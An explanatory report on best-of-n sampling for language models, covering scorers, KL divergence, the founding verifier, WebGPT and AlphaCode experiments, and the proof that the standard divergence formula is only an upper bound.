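# Best-of-n sampling: how selecting among a model's outputs lifts it above its demonstrators, and what its divergence bound guarantees

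## Sampling, scoring and selecting: the basic terms

Best-of-n sampling gets better outputs from a language model, a program that generates text, without changing the model. A computer draws n outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the output with the highest score. Developers use the method for mathematics problems, computer code and chat replies, and researchers often use it as a baseline when they test more elaborate techniques. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) links related techniques to the "Pro" tiers of commercial chatbots, which use extra computation on each query.

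The method has attracted theoretical attention because it can take a model that has only learned to imitate people and return better work than those people typically produce. Every output it returns is still one that the model could have produced without selection, which makes it possible to calculate a limit on how far selection shifts the model's behaviour. Working out how much safety this limit provides is harder, and requires defining some terms first.

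### From demonstrations to a distribution

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, so an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. For an answer of several hundred tokens, the product is usually tiny, and two sampled answers rarely match word for word.

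Developers first train the model on a large body of text, and then usually on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses that people wrote. In this report, a demonstrator is a person whose recorded outputs the model learned to reproduce. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the tokens the demonstrators wrote. Where demonstrators disagree, the model divides its probability among their responses. If seven in ten demonstrators get an arithmetic problem right and three make the same mistake, a model that fits them perfectly makes that mistake three times in ten.

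Training therefore produces a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, which researchers call a policy. The base policy is the model's own distribution before any selection. An imitation policy is a base policy trained only to predict what demonstrators would produce. Many base policies are not imitation policies, because developers have trained the model further on human preferences or on automatically checked tasks.

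Two samples for one prompt differ because the software picks each token at random according to its probability, and an early difference changes the context for every later token. A setting called temperature controls how much the samples differ. The software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At temperature 1 they keep those values. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 the leading token falls to about 47%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the most probable token every time, so all n samples are identical and selecting among them has no effect.

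Lambert gives temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 as common settings for a close relative of best-of-n. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a typical best-of-n experiment, which samples 16 responses per prompt at temperature 1 and selects the highest-scoring response separately for each of 20 scorers. The experiment also sets "top-p" to 0.95, which means that each token is sampled from only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Settings like these change the distribution, so they are part of the definition of the base policy, and the same model at two different temperatures counts as two different base policies.

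### The procedure

For a given prompt, best-of-n has three steps:

1. Draw n outputs independently from the base policy.
2. Give each output a score.
3. Return the output with the highest score.

In Lambert's example, four outputs for one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the procedure returns the first. Only the order of the scores matters, so scores of 70, 3, 5 and 2 would lead to the same choice. If two outputs tie for first place, any tie-breaking rule will do.

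The procedure needs no access to the model's internals. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) treat both the model and the scorer as black boxes and measure the computation required by the number of samples drawn and scored. The n outputs are independent, so a computer can generate them in parallel, but each one still adds to the total computation. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes a trade-off in which each extra sample raises the expected score by less than the one before, while the computation spent on generation keeps growing.

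The outputs that best-of-n returns for a given prompt follow their own distribution, called the best-of-n policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, illustrate it with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With a reliable scorer, best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws are the worse one, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. For n = 3 that is 12.5%, so best-of-n returns the better output 87.5% of the time, up from 50% for a single draw, without changing the model's parameters.

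### Kinds of scorer

The word "scorer" covers anything that ranks the samples.

An exact checker accepts an output if and only if it is correct. For example, a few lines of code can check a completed sudoku by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the grid matches the puzzle. The standard example in research is a proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal proof and is exact if the theorem is stated correctly. Programmers' test suites are usually not exact, because a faulty program can pass every test. An exact checker typically gives a correct output a score of 1 and an incorrect one a score of 0. If none of the n samples is correct, they all score 0 and the procedure returns a wrong answer, but the user can see that it failed the check.

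A learned verifier is a trained model that estimates how likely an output is to be correct. For example, a homework app might use one to read a worked solution to a word problem and, without an answer key, estimate an 85% probability that the final answer is right. The estimate can be too high or too low.

A reward model gives a graded score, and its usual territory is work that has no single right answer. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots, and asks which is better. No checker can settle that. Developers instead show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and train a model to predict the choice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, set out the standard version, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. It takes the probability that people prefer output A to output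 B to be

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points to 88%. The data fix only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, so a score of 3 means nothing alone. Best-of-n copes with this easily, since it only ever compares outputs for one prompt.

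Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. Reward models rely on this difference. A scorer trained on comparisons can therefore contain information that the demonstrations lack, though it also contains the noise and inconsistency of the people who made the comparisons.

The proxy score is the score the scorer gives an output, and true quality is what users care about. With an exact checker, the two agree on correctness, but correctness may not be all the user wants. Liu and colleagues note that automatic checks do not capture tone, helpfulness or safety. With learned verifiers and reward models, the proxy score can differ from true quality on any given output, and Huang and colleagues prove that drawing too many samples can then make the result worse.

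### Voting, thresholds, training and reranking

Several other methods also draw many samples, and it is easy to confuse them with best-of-n.

Majority voting returns the most common final answer and uses no scorer. Suppose ten samples for a mathematics problem give the answer 42 six times and the correct answer, 54, four times. Voting returns 42, while best-of-n with an exact checker returns 54 and would do so even if only one of the ten samples were correct. Voting is still useful when no scorer is available, as long as the correct answer is also the most common. It requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it is of little use for essays.

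A threshold rule draws samples until one scores above a fixed cut-off, then returns that one. In the example with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, a rule with a cut-off of 0.4 would return either the 0.7 or the 0.5, whichever came first. With a cut-off of 0.8, it would reject all four and keep drawing. The number of samples a threshold rule needs is therefore unpredictable, and it may never return anything. Best-of-n draws a fixed number of samples and always returns one, however poor. Among outputs that clear the cut-off, a threshold rule preserves the base policy's proportions, whereas best-of-n still favours the higher-scoring ones.

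In statistics, a related technique called rejection sampling means drawing from a simple distribution and discarding the draws that fail a test. As Lambert explains, language-model researchers have borrowed the name for generating outputs (10 to 30 or more per prompt in successful cases), scoring them, and then training the model on the highest-scoring ones. They can select the best outputs for each prompt or the best across all prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four outputs each, taking the five best outputs overall picks two from the third prompt and none from the fifth.

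Training of this kind permanently changes the model, as does reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Best-of-n uses the scorer "as a reranker rather than as a training objective", in the words of Liu and colleagues. It generates n samples for every query, while a trained model does its extra computation once, in training, and then answers with a single sample. Developers can combine the two approaches. Beirami and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2, whose developers used best-of-n outputs as training examples, and later work that trains new models to reproduce the best-of-n policy with a single sample.

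Reranking is the broader term for step 3, selecting the top-scoring item from a list. The list can come from any source, such as several models, a search engine or a group of human writers. Best-of-n is the special case in which the list consists of n independent draws from one base policy. Its mathematical guarantees depend on that condition, so they do not carry over to reranking in general.

### Measuring drift: KL divergence

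Selection changes the distribution of outputs, and the usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. To calculate it, take each output's probability under the new policy and divide it by its probability under the base policy. This is the likelihood ratio. Then take the natural logarithm of each ratio, and average these logarithms over the outputs that the new policy produces:

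KL(new ‖ base) = Σ new(y) × ln( new(y) / base(y) )

Suppose a base policy produces a good answer and a bad answer equally often, and a new policy produces the good one 90% of the time. The good answer's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and its logarithm is 0.588. The bad answer's ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and its logarithm is −1.609. The average, weighted by the new policy's probabilities, is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.37 nats. The nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

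The divergence describes how quickly an observer who sees only outputs could tell which policy produced them. Each output multiplies the observer's odds in favour of the new policy by its likelihood ratio. At 0.37 nats the typical factor is about 1.45 per output, so ten independent outputs would typically raise the odds about fortyfold. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero and the observer can never tell them apart. If the new policy sometimes produces an output that the base policy never would, the divergence is infinite, because one such output would identify the new policy with certainty. The divergence of best-of-n is always finite, since everything it returns was drawn from the base policy.

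KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, even though it is often called "KL distance". In the example, measuring from 90/10 to 50/50 instead gives 0.51 nats. With the new policy first, the divergence rises steeply when selection favours outputs the base policy rarely produces. Imitation training uses the opposite order. Lambert shows that fitting a model to demonstrations amounts to minimising the divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's. That order penalises the model for missing anything the demonstrators do, which pushes it to cover their weak work as well as their best.

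KL divergence became the standard measure of drift largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers who train a model against a reward model commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score, to stop the model from drifting towards outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. KL divergence is also easy to estimate, because language models provide the probabilities of their outputs. The estimate is the new policy's log-probability minus the base model's, averaged over outputs sampled from the new policy. Researchers also use KL divergence to compare methods, plotting the expected score against it to see which method gains most for a given amount of drift. Best-of-n can go on the same chart as reinforcement learning, even though it involves no training.

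The further claim that low divergence preserves a model's abilities has some experimental support. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who trained models on new tasks and measured how much their performance on earlier tasks declined. The KL divergence between the original and retrained models, with the original as the first argument, accounted for about 96% of the variation in forgetting. Unlike retraining, best-of-n leaves the model's parameters fixed, so it causes no forgetting and changes only which outputs reach the user.

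With a scorer and a unit for measuring drift, we can ask how, as n increases, selection improves on the base policy and the demonstrators behind it, and how far it can move the model. Beirami and colleagues prove an upper bound on this movement that grows only as the logarithm of n.

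## In what sense selection goes beyond the demonstrators

The claim that a model outperforms the people it learned from can mean three different things:

- Its output beats the average demonstration.
- Its output beats what the best demonstrator usually does.
- Its output contains something that no demonstrator would produce.

With a good enough scorer, selection can lift an imitation policy above the average demonstration and above the best demonstrator's usual work. It cannot create anything new, but it can turn a novel output that the model rarely samples into a common one.

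### What extra attempts can and cannot do

Suppose five programmers supply equal numbers of demonstrations for one task. The best of them writes a working program 60% of the time, and each of the others 20%. An imitation policy that fits all five perfectly succeeds 28% of the time, the same rate as the average demonstration. If an exact checker picks out working programs, the success rate rises to 48% with two samples and 63% with three, which beats the best programmer.

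In that comparison, the model gets three attempts and the programmer gets one. If she also wrote three programs and kept one that passed, she would succeed 94% of the time, and the model would need nine samples to overtake her. The model's advantage comes from making more attempts, and it matters in practice because an extra attempt usually costs far less from a model than from a person.

A model can also beat the average demonstration without a scorer. On the arithmetic problem that seven in ten demonstrators get right and three get wrong in the same way, an imitation policy sampled at a temperature near zero gives the majority's correct answer every time. To measure what selection adds, researchers therefore have to compare the selected output with a single sample from the same model at a well-tuned temperature, as well as with people's answers.

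Selection only chooses among the base policy's samples, so any novelty has to come from that policy. If an imitation policy copies its demonstrators perfectly, the probability it gives any output is the average of the demonstrators' probabilities for that output. An output that none of them would write has a probability of zero, so it never appears among the samples.

Real models copy their demonstrators imperfectly, which leaves some room for novelty. Suppose one demonstrator always gets the first half of a proof right and the second half wrong, and another does the reverse. A perfect imitator writes like one or the other and always fails. An imperfect one might pick a demonstrator to imitate at random, separately for each half, and then a quarter of its proofs would join the two good halves, which neither demonstrator would have done. Selecting among eight samples with a proof checker raises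 the success rate from 25% to 90%, but the new proof comes from how the model generalised, not from the selection.

### What the scorer has to supply

If the scorer assigned scores at random, best-of-n outputs would follow the base policy's distribution however large n was. Selection therefore improves outputs only because scores are related to quality. The scores carry information from outside the demonstrations, such as the rules of a puzzle, an answer key or people's preferences between pairs of answers.

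Selection therefore helps most where judging is easier than producing. Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can still check a finished grid in a minute or two, but a person who cannot make a good ten-year economic forecast will usually struggle to recognise one. And if the judges hold the same misconception as the demonstrators, a scorer trained on their judgments will reward it, and selection will make it more common.

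### The founding experiments

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tested whether a model can judge solutions to school mathematics problems more easily than it can write them. They collected 8,500 problems with written solutions. A typical problem asks how many cookies each of 16 people gets from a week's baking. They trained a version of GPT-3, an early large language model, on 7,500 of the problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether it reached the correct final answer. They then trained a verifier on the labels. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions, and the verifier chose the one to use as the answer.

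This pair of 6-billion-parameter models slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. However, if the computation per answer grows in proportion to the number of parameters, writing 100 answers with the small model takes more than three times as much computation as writing one with the large model, not counting the verifier's computation.

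Several of Cobbe and colleagues' results bear on whether judging is easier than solving. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggests that judging needed less capacity. They suspected that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. Verification did not help when there were few training problems, which they believe was because the verifier memorised answers. In an early case of overoptimization, accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

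The experiment also showed that the model with the best accuracy on a single guess may be a poor choice for generating many guesses to select from. Accuracy on a single guess kept improving over 100 passes through the training data. The share of problems solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped sharply, because the guesses became too alike. The researchers stopped training after two passes.

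Selection made up for some of the model's careless errors but still left it well short of its demonstrators, the people who wrote the solutions. The researchers estimated that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem in the set.

Two months later, a model trained by imitation did beat its own demonstrators when its outputs were selected. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that answers questions by browsing the web. The researchers paid contractors to research and answer questions in a simple text-based browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations, which recorded each search, click and quotation along with the final answer. They also trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between pairs of model-written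 answers. For each new question, the largest model made 64 separate attempts, and the reward model picked one.

Judges preferred the selected answer to a demonstrator's answer 56% of the time, counting ties as half, and to a single answer from the same cloned model 68% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale these are leads of about 0.24 and 0.75 points, which would put the model without selection half a point below the demonstrators, winning roughly 37% of comparisons against them. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate comparisons, but it suggests that selection took the model from below its demonstrators to slightly above them. Nakano and colleagues conclude that human feedback was essential, since they would not expect imitation alone to pass 50%. They allow that an imitator might do so by being less noisy than the people it copies.

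The 56% figure supports the claim about the average demonstration, but it does not show that the model beat its best demonstrator, because the comparison pooled all participants' answers. Several dozen contractors supplied the project's data, with about half coming from five people, and the best of them could still have beaten the model even though it narrowly beat the group as a whole. On factual accuracy, the model did only about as well as the demonstrators.

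Judging answers was only somewhat easier than producing them here. A comparison took about 10 minutes and a demonstration about 15, and two contractors who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time. To help the judges, the researchers required the model to cite web pages, so the contractors only had to decide whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, without doing their own research. This works badly when the source is poor. In one failure the researchers published, the best-of-64 model asserted that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

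Selection in WebGPT improved answers partly by drawing on more web pages, so the scorer was not its only source of new information. Sixty-four attempts can visit many more websites than one, and the reward model then judges what they found with hindsight. Nakano and colleagues offer this as one reason selection beat reinforcement learning, which won only 58% of comparisons with the cloned model.

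AlphaCode, a system that DeepMind built for programming contests, took the approach to a far larger scale. Contest problems come with a few example tests, while the organisers judge entries on hidden ones. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe how the system chose its entries:

1. Sample a very large number of programs, up to a million per problem in the biggest experiments.
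2. Discard every program that fails the example tests, which removes about 99% of them.
3. Run the survivors on further inputs and group together the programs that behave alike.
4. Submit one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

This differs from best-of-n because it submits up to ten outputs and uses a form of voting to choose among the outputs left after filtering. It still shows how much depends on the scorer. When the researchers picked ten programs at random, the share of problems solved stayed flat as they drew more samples. With filtering and grouping, the share kept rising and reached 34.2% of a validation set at a million samples per problem, although a perfect selector would have solved many more.

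Li and colleagues then simulated entering AlphaCode in ten contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the median contestant, with results ranging from the top 21% in one contest to the top 74% in another. Much of its training data consisted of programs by earlier contestants, so the simulation in effect compared it with the kind of people who supplied its demonstrations, and it ranked far below the best of them.

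The researchers also checked for copying. AlphaCode's solutions shared passages with the training data about as often as human solutions did. These passages were mostly routine code for reading input, and when the researchers examined 50 solutions closely, they found no sign of copied core logic. The programs were therefore new, but a competent contestant could have written programs like them, so they fall short of something no demonstrator would produce.

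### Parallel sampling in current systems

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning that the system does several pieces of work at once while it answers. Best-of-n fits that description, as would voting or merging several drafts into one.

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford and Google, calls best-of-n a key ingredient in many methods that spend extra computation at answer time. Citing Luong and colleagues, it adds that such methods have been credited as a major contributor to leading models' gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

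All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports that selection raised a coding agent's success rate on a benchmark of real software issues from 60.6% to 66.4%. The company ran the agent five times, discarded patches that failed certain tests, and kept the one that a trained critic scored highest. These are the company's own numbers. ByteDance's software engineering researchers had a language model choose among candidate patches and found that it chose best from five or six. With eight or nine, it did worse than with three or four, even though the larger sets more often contained a correct patch.

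The base policies in these systems are no longer pure imitators, because developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning. According to Lee and colleagues, repeated sampling followed by imperfect checking is now also part of many training methods. AlphaCode had already moved partly beyond imitation. Its researchers labelled each training program as correct or incorrect so that they could later ask the model for a correct one, and they used a form of reinforcement learning on recorded solutions.

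If such a system beats human experts, some of its advantage may come from training that rewarded results, which can also lead a model to readily produce solutions that no person would write. Selection accounts only for the gap between the chosen output and a single sample from the same model, which was 5.8 percentage points in All Hands AI's case.

The gains from training and selection can also overlap. When Li and colleagues added the correctness labels and reinforcement learning to a small version of AlphaCode, the share of problems it solved rose from 6.8% to 12.4% with 1,000 samples per problem, but only from 22.4% to 24.2% with a million. Heavy sampling with selection could achieve much of what the extra training did. Nakano and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning added little to a model that already used best-of-64. They suggest two possible reasons: both methods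 optimized the same reward model, and reinforcement learning had made the model's attempts less varied.

### Whether selection only reveals what the model could already do

Every output that best-of-n returns came from the base policy, so one can object that selection only reveals ability the policy already had. To motivate their method, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that most models "already possess the capability to solve many tasks", because repeated runs often include at least one success. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a perfect selector choosing among all runs on the public leaderboard would solve 98.9% of the tasks. That figure pools runs from many systems, so it overstates what any one model could do.

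Kwok and colleagues also reply that using this hidden ability requires a verifier that can reliably distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. Their own verifier reached 86.5% on the benchmark. In a separate test, it scored a successful run above a failed run on the same task 78.3% of the time at best.

The disagreement depends on what "could" means. Language models give every possible next token some probability, so a model could write any text unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. A program that picks characters at random could also write any text, but choosing from 26 letters and a space, it would need about 4 × 10²⁸ attempts on average to type one particular 20-character sentence. Nobody would say that it knows how to write the sentence, and even a perfect checker would not make it useful. "Could" is therefore meaningful only if it refers to a realistic number of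 attempts.

Some outputs appear only once in 10,000 samples. The proof that joins its steps by chance becomes about this rare when it has 13 steps instead of two, because a model with an even chance of getting each step right has a 1 in 8,192 chance of getting all 13 right. A user who asks once will almost certainly not see such an output. Drawing 10,000 samples gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and drawing about 30,000 gives a 95% chance.

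Someone still has to find the good output among the samples. Picking the best of 10,000 answers by a knockout tournament of paired comparisons takes 9,999 comparisons. At ten minutes each, the time WebGPT's contractors needed, that is about 42 working weeks. A test suite that takes a tenth of a second per program could check 10,000 programs in 17 minutes. In practice, then, only a user with the test suite can get the output.

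AlphaCode's results show that such cases are common. The best version solved 21.0% of validation problems with 1,000 samples per problem and 34.2% with a million. Roughly one problem in eight therefore required very heavy sampling and a way to sort the results.

The base policy does limit what selection can achieve, as the objection says. On about 8% of the validation problems, a million samples from AlphaCode's largest model included no program that passed even the example tests, so no selector could have helped. But the objection is a poor guide to what a deployed system will do. A tester who looks at a few single answers will miss behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 samples, while a user with a suitable scorer can get it on demand. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but it tests Pro separately where it judges that the parallel setting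 could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

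## The best-of-n distribution and its KL bound

Selection can make an output at most n times as probable as it was under the base policy. The KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the base policy grows roughly as the logarithm of n. Both results follow from a short calculation about ranks, so they hold regardless of what the outputs contain or what the scorer rewards.

### From ranks to a density

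For a single prompt, we can arrange every output the base policy could produce along a line, from the lowest-scoring on the left to the highest-scoring on the right. Each output gets a width equal to its probability under the base policy, so the line has length 1. An output's position on the line is its quantile, u. An output at u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what the base policy produces. For now, we assume that no two outputs have the same score and that each takes up a negligible width.

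Drawing one output from the base policy is then the same as picking a point on the line uniformly at random. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. The kept point lies to the left of u only if all n points do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the kept point, n·uⁿ⁻¹.

The base policy has a density of 1 everywhere on the line, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the likelihood ratio of an output at quantile u. With four samples the ratio is 4u³. Selection makes outputs at the very top four times as probable, the median output half as probable, and an output at the 25th percentile one-sixteenth as probable. The ratio passes 1 at u = 0.63. With 64 samples it passes 1 at u = 0.94, so only the top 6% or so of outputs become more probable.

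### No output becomes more than n times as likely

The likelihood ratio is largest at u = 1, where it equals n. A simpler argument gives the same cap without the assumptions about widths and ties. Best-of-n can return an output only if at least one of the n draws produced it. If each draw produces it with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np.

The argument also applies to groups of outputs. If one in 10,000 of the base policy's answers contains a particular mistake, at most 64 in 10,000 best-of-64 answers contain it, even if the scorer ranks answers with that mistake above all others.

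The cap on the likelihood ratios also limits the KL divergence. The divergence is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, none of which exceeds ln n, so it cannot exceed ln n either. The exact calculation gives a slightly lower figure.

### Integrating to get the divergence

The KL divergence multiplies the new policy's density by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and adds up the results along the line:

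KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ × ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du

The logarithm splits into two parts, ln n and (n − 1) × ln u. The first part is a constant, so its average is simply ln n. The second part requires the average of ln u under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is the integral of n·uⁿ⁻¹ × ln u. The function uⁿ × ln u − uⁿ/n has exactly that as its derivative. It rises or falls from 0 at the left end of the line to −1/n at the right end, so the average of ln u is −1/n. Putting the parts together gives

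KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For two samples this is 0.693 − 0.5, or 0.19 nats. The table also gives the exponential of the divergence, the factor by which one output typically raises an observer's odds that selection took place.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Typical likelihood ratio | Share of the base policy's outputs that become more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 37% |
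| 16 | 1.84 | 6.3 | 17% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 24 | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 368 | 0.69% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 368,000 | 0.0014% |

Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 nats to the divergence. Going from 64 samples to a million multiplies the computation by more than 15,000 and the divergence by about four.

*Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI article by Hilton and Gao, gives an intuition for the leading term. Best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. A threshold rule that returned only outputs from the top 1/n would have a divergence of exactly ln n, because it would multiply the probability of each of those outputs by n. For n = 64 that is 4.16 nats. The divergence of best-of-64 is almost a nat lower because about 37% of the time none of its 64 draws lands in the top 1/64, and it returns an output from further down.

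The article treats the divergence's slow, logarithmic growth with n as a drawback. In the authors' work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality started to fall, and best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence. They conclude that best-of-n suits only a small amount of optimization. People interested in safety can find the same slow growth reassuring, but that is a different claim and needs separate examination.

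### How an upper bound passed for an equation

Researchers treated the formula as an exact equation for several years. In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) sampled N summaries from a supervised model at temperature 0.7, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and listed a KL divergence for each N, computed "analytically" from the formula. The base policy is therefore the model at temperature 0.7, so the figures do not measure divergence from the model at temperature 1.

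The formula is convenient because it depends only on n, whereas measuring a fine-tuned model's divergence requires sampling texts from it. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports both kinds of figure in one table. The researchers used 2,000 sampled texts of 64 tokens each to estimate a divergence of 0.55 nats for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. For best-of-64, they calculated 3.17 nats from the formula.

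OpenAI's article presents the formula as exact provided that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability. This is the derivation's assumption of negligible widths. No language model strictly meets it, because every text a model can write has positive probability.

Beirami and colleagues circulated a correction in 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They found the equality in six earlier papers, including the three above, and proved that for a language model the formula is only an upper bound.

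Their proof goes back to the line of outputs and gives each one its real width. Suppose an output occupies the stretch from a to b, so that its base probability is b − a. Best-of-n returns it when the rightmost of the n points falls inside that stretch, which happens with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. Its likelihood ratio is therefore (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a), which is the average of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the stretch. In the smooth calculation, the likelihood ratio keeps rising from a to b. In reality every point on the stretch stands for the same text, so the ratio is flat there, and flattening the ratio while keeping its average can only lower the divergence. The amount lost on each stretch is itself a KL divergence multiplied by a probability, so it cannot be negative. Adding up the stretches gives

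KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

for every prompt, and therefore also for the average over any collection of prompts.

Beirami and colleagues use an example model with three possible outputs, whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. With four samples, best-of-n returns the worst output with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, the middle one with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 64.8%, and the best one the remaining 34.4% of the time. The likelihood ratios are 0.027, 1.08 and 3.44, all below the cap of 4. The KL divergence is 0.45 nats, compared with the 0.64 given by the formula.

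### Where the formula is far off

The gap between the formula and the true divergence can grow without limit, as the opening section's example of a good and a bad answer with equal probability shows. Beirami and colleagues calculate the exact divergence as ln 2 minus the entropy of best-of-n's answer, which is bad with probability 1/2ⁿ. This is 0.46 nats with four samples and 0.69 with sixteen. It never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, because best-of-n can at most double the probability of the good answer. The formula gives 1.84 nats for sixteen samples and 12.82 for a million.

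Any pass-or-fail scorer behaves like this coin with a different bias. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts and best-of-n chooses among correct answers in their original proportions, no answer's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/p, so the divergence stays below ln(1/p) for every n. For a problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts, that limit is 4.6 nats, but the formula gives a higher value from about 270 samples onwards.

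Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. At temperatures near zero, selection changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero, but the formula still gives 3.17 nats for 64 samples.

With a mixture of common and rare outputs, the true divergence rises in steps. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the model has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. With a hundred samples, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best output, and the divergence is about 1.4 nats, close to ln 4. It stays near that level until n approaches 10,000, when the best output starts to appear among the samples. The divergence then rises to 5.7 nats at 10,000 samples and eventually to ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. The formula rises smoothly instead, from 3.6 nats at a hundred samples to 8.2 at 10,000.

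In general, the divergence approaches ln(1/p) as n grows, where p is now the base probability of the single highest-scoring output. The formula seriously overstates the divergence once n is much larger than 1/p, and the gap then grows roughly as ln(n × p).

### Where it is nearly exact

The formula is usually accurate for long outputs. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output, so the formula is close whenever n² × δ is small. With 64 samples and no output more likely than one in a million, the gap is at most about 0.008 nats. If the most likely output instead has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound with the same number of samples is about 8 nats, which is uninformative because it exceeds the formula's value.

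The theorem has a sharper version that replaces δ with the probability that two independent samples match exactly. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n samples, so the gap is at most four times the expected number of matching pairs. A developer can therefore roughly test the formula by counting duplicates. If many batches of 64 answers contain about one exact duplicate pair per hundred batches, the formula is off by at most about 0.04 nats. Essays and long explanations should pass this test easily, but short factual answers often will not. Lowering the temperature makes duplicates more common for every kind of prompt.

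The researchers tested this on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter open model from Google, sampling at temperature 1. For prompts that leave little room for variety, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was noticeably too high with only about 20 samples. They chose the prompts by hand to illustrate different cases, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

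The formula can overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n but never understate it, which limits the damage to earlier work. Beirami and colleagues therefore describe charts that use the formula to plot reward against divergence as conservative, since the true curves for best-of-n are at least as favourable as the published ones. When researchers compare best-of-n with a retrained model whose divergence they measured, as in the summarization table, they are comparing an upper bound (3.17 nats) with an estimate (0.55 nats).

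### Estimating the true divergence

Calculating the exact divergence means knowing the score and probability of every possible output, which is out of the question for real text. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses only the base probability of the output that best-of-n returned, which the model supplies anyway. Call it ε. The estimate is

(1 − ε)ⁿ × [ln n + (n − 1) × ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

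The expression treats the returned output as the highest-scoring one, a block of width ε at the right-hand end of the line, and treats everything to its left as smooth. The first term is the smooth calculation stopped at 1 − ε, and the second is the block's contribution. When n × ε is tiny, their sum is close to the old formula. When n × ε is large, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ln(1/ε), which is also the limit of the true divergence if the returned output is the best one.

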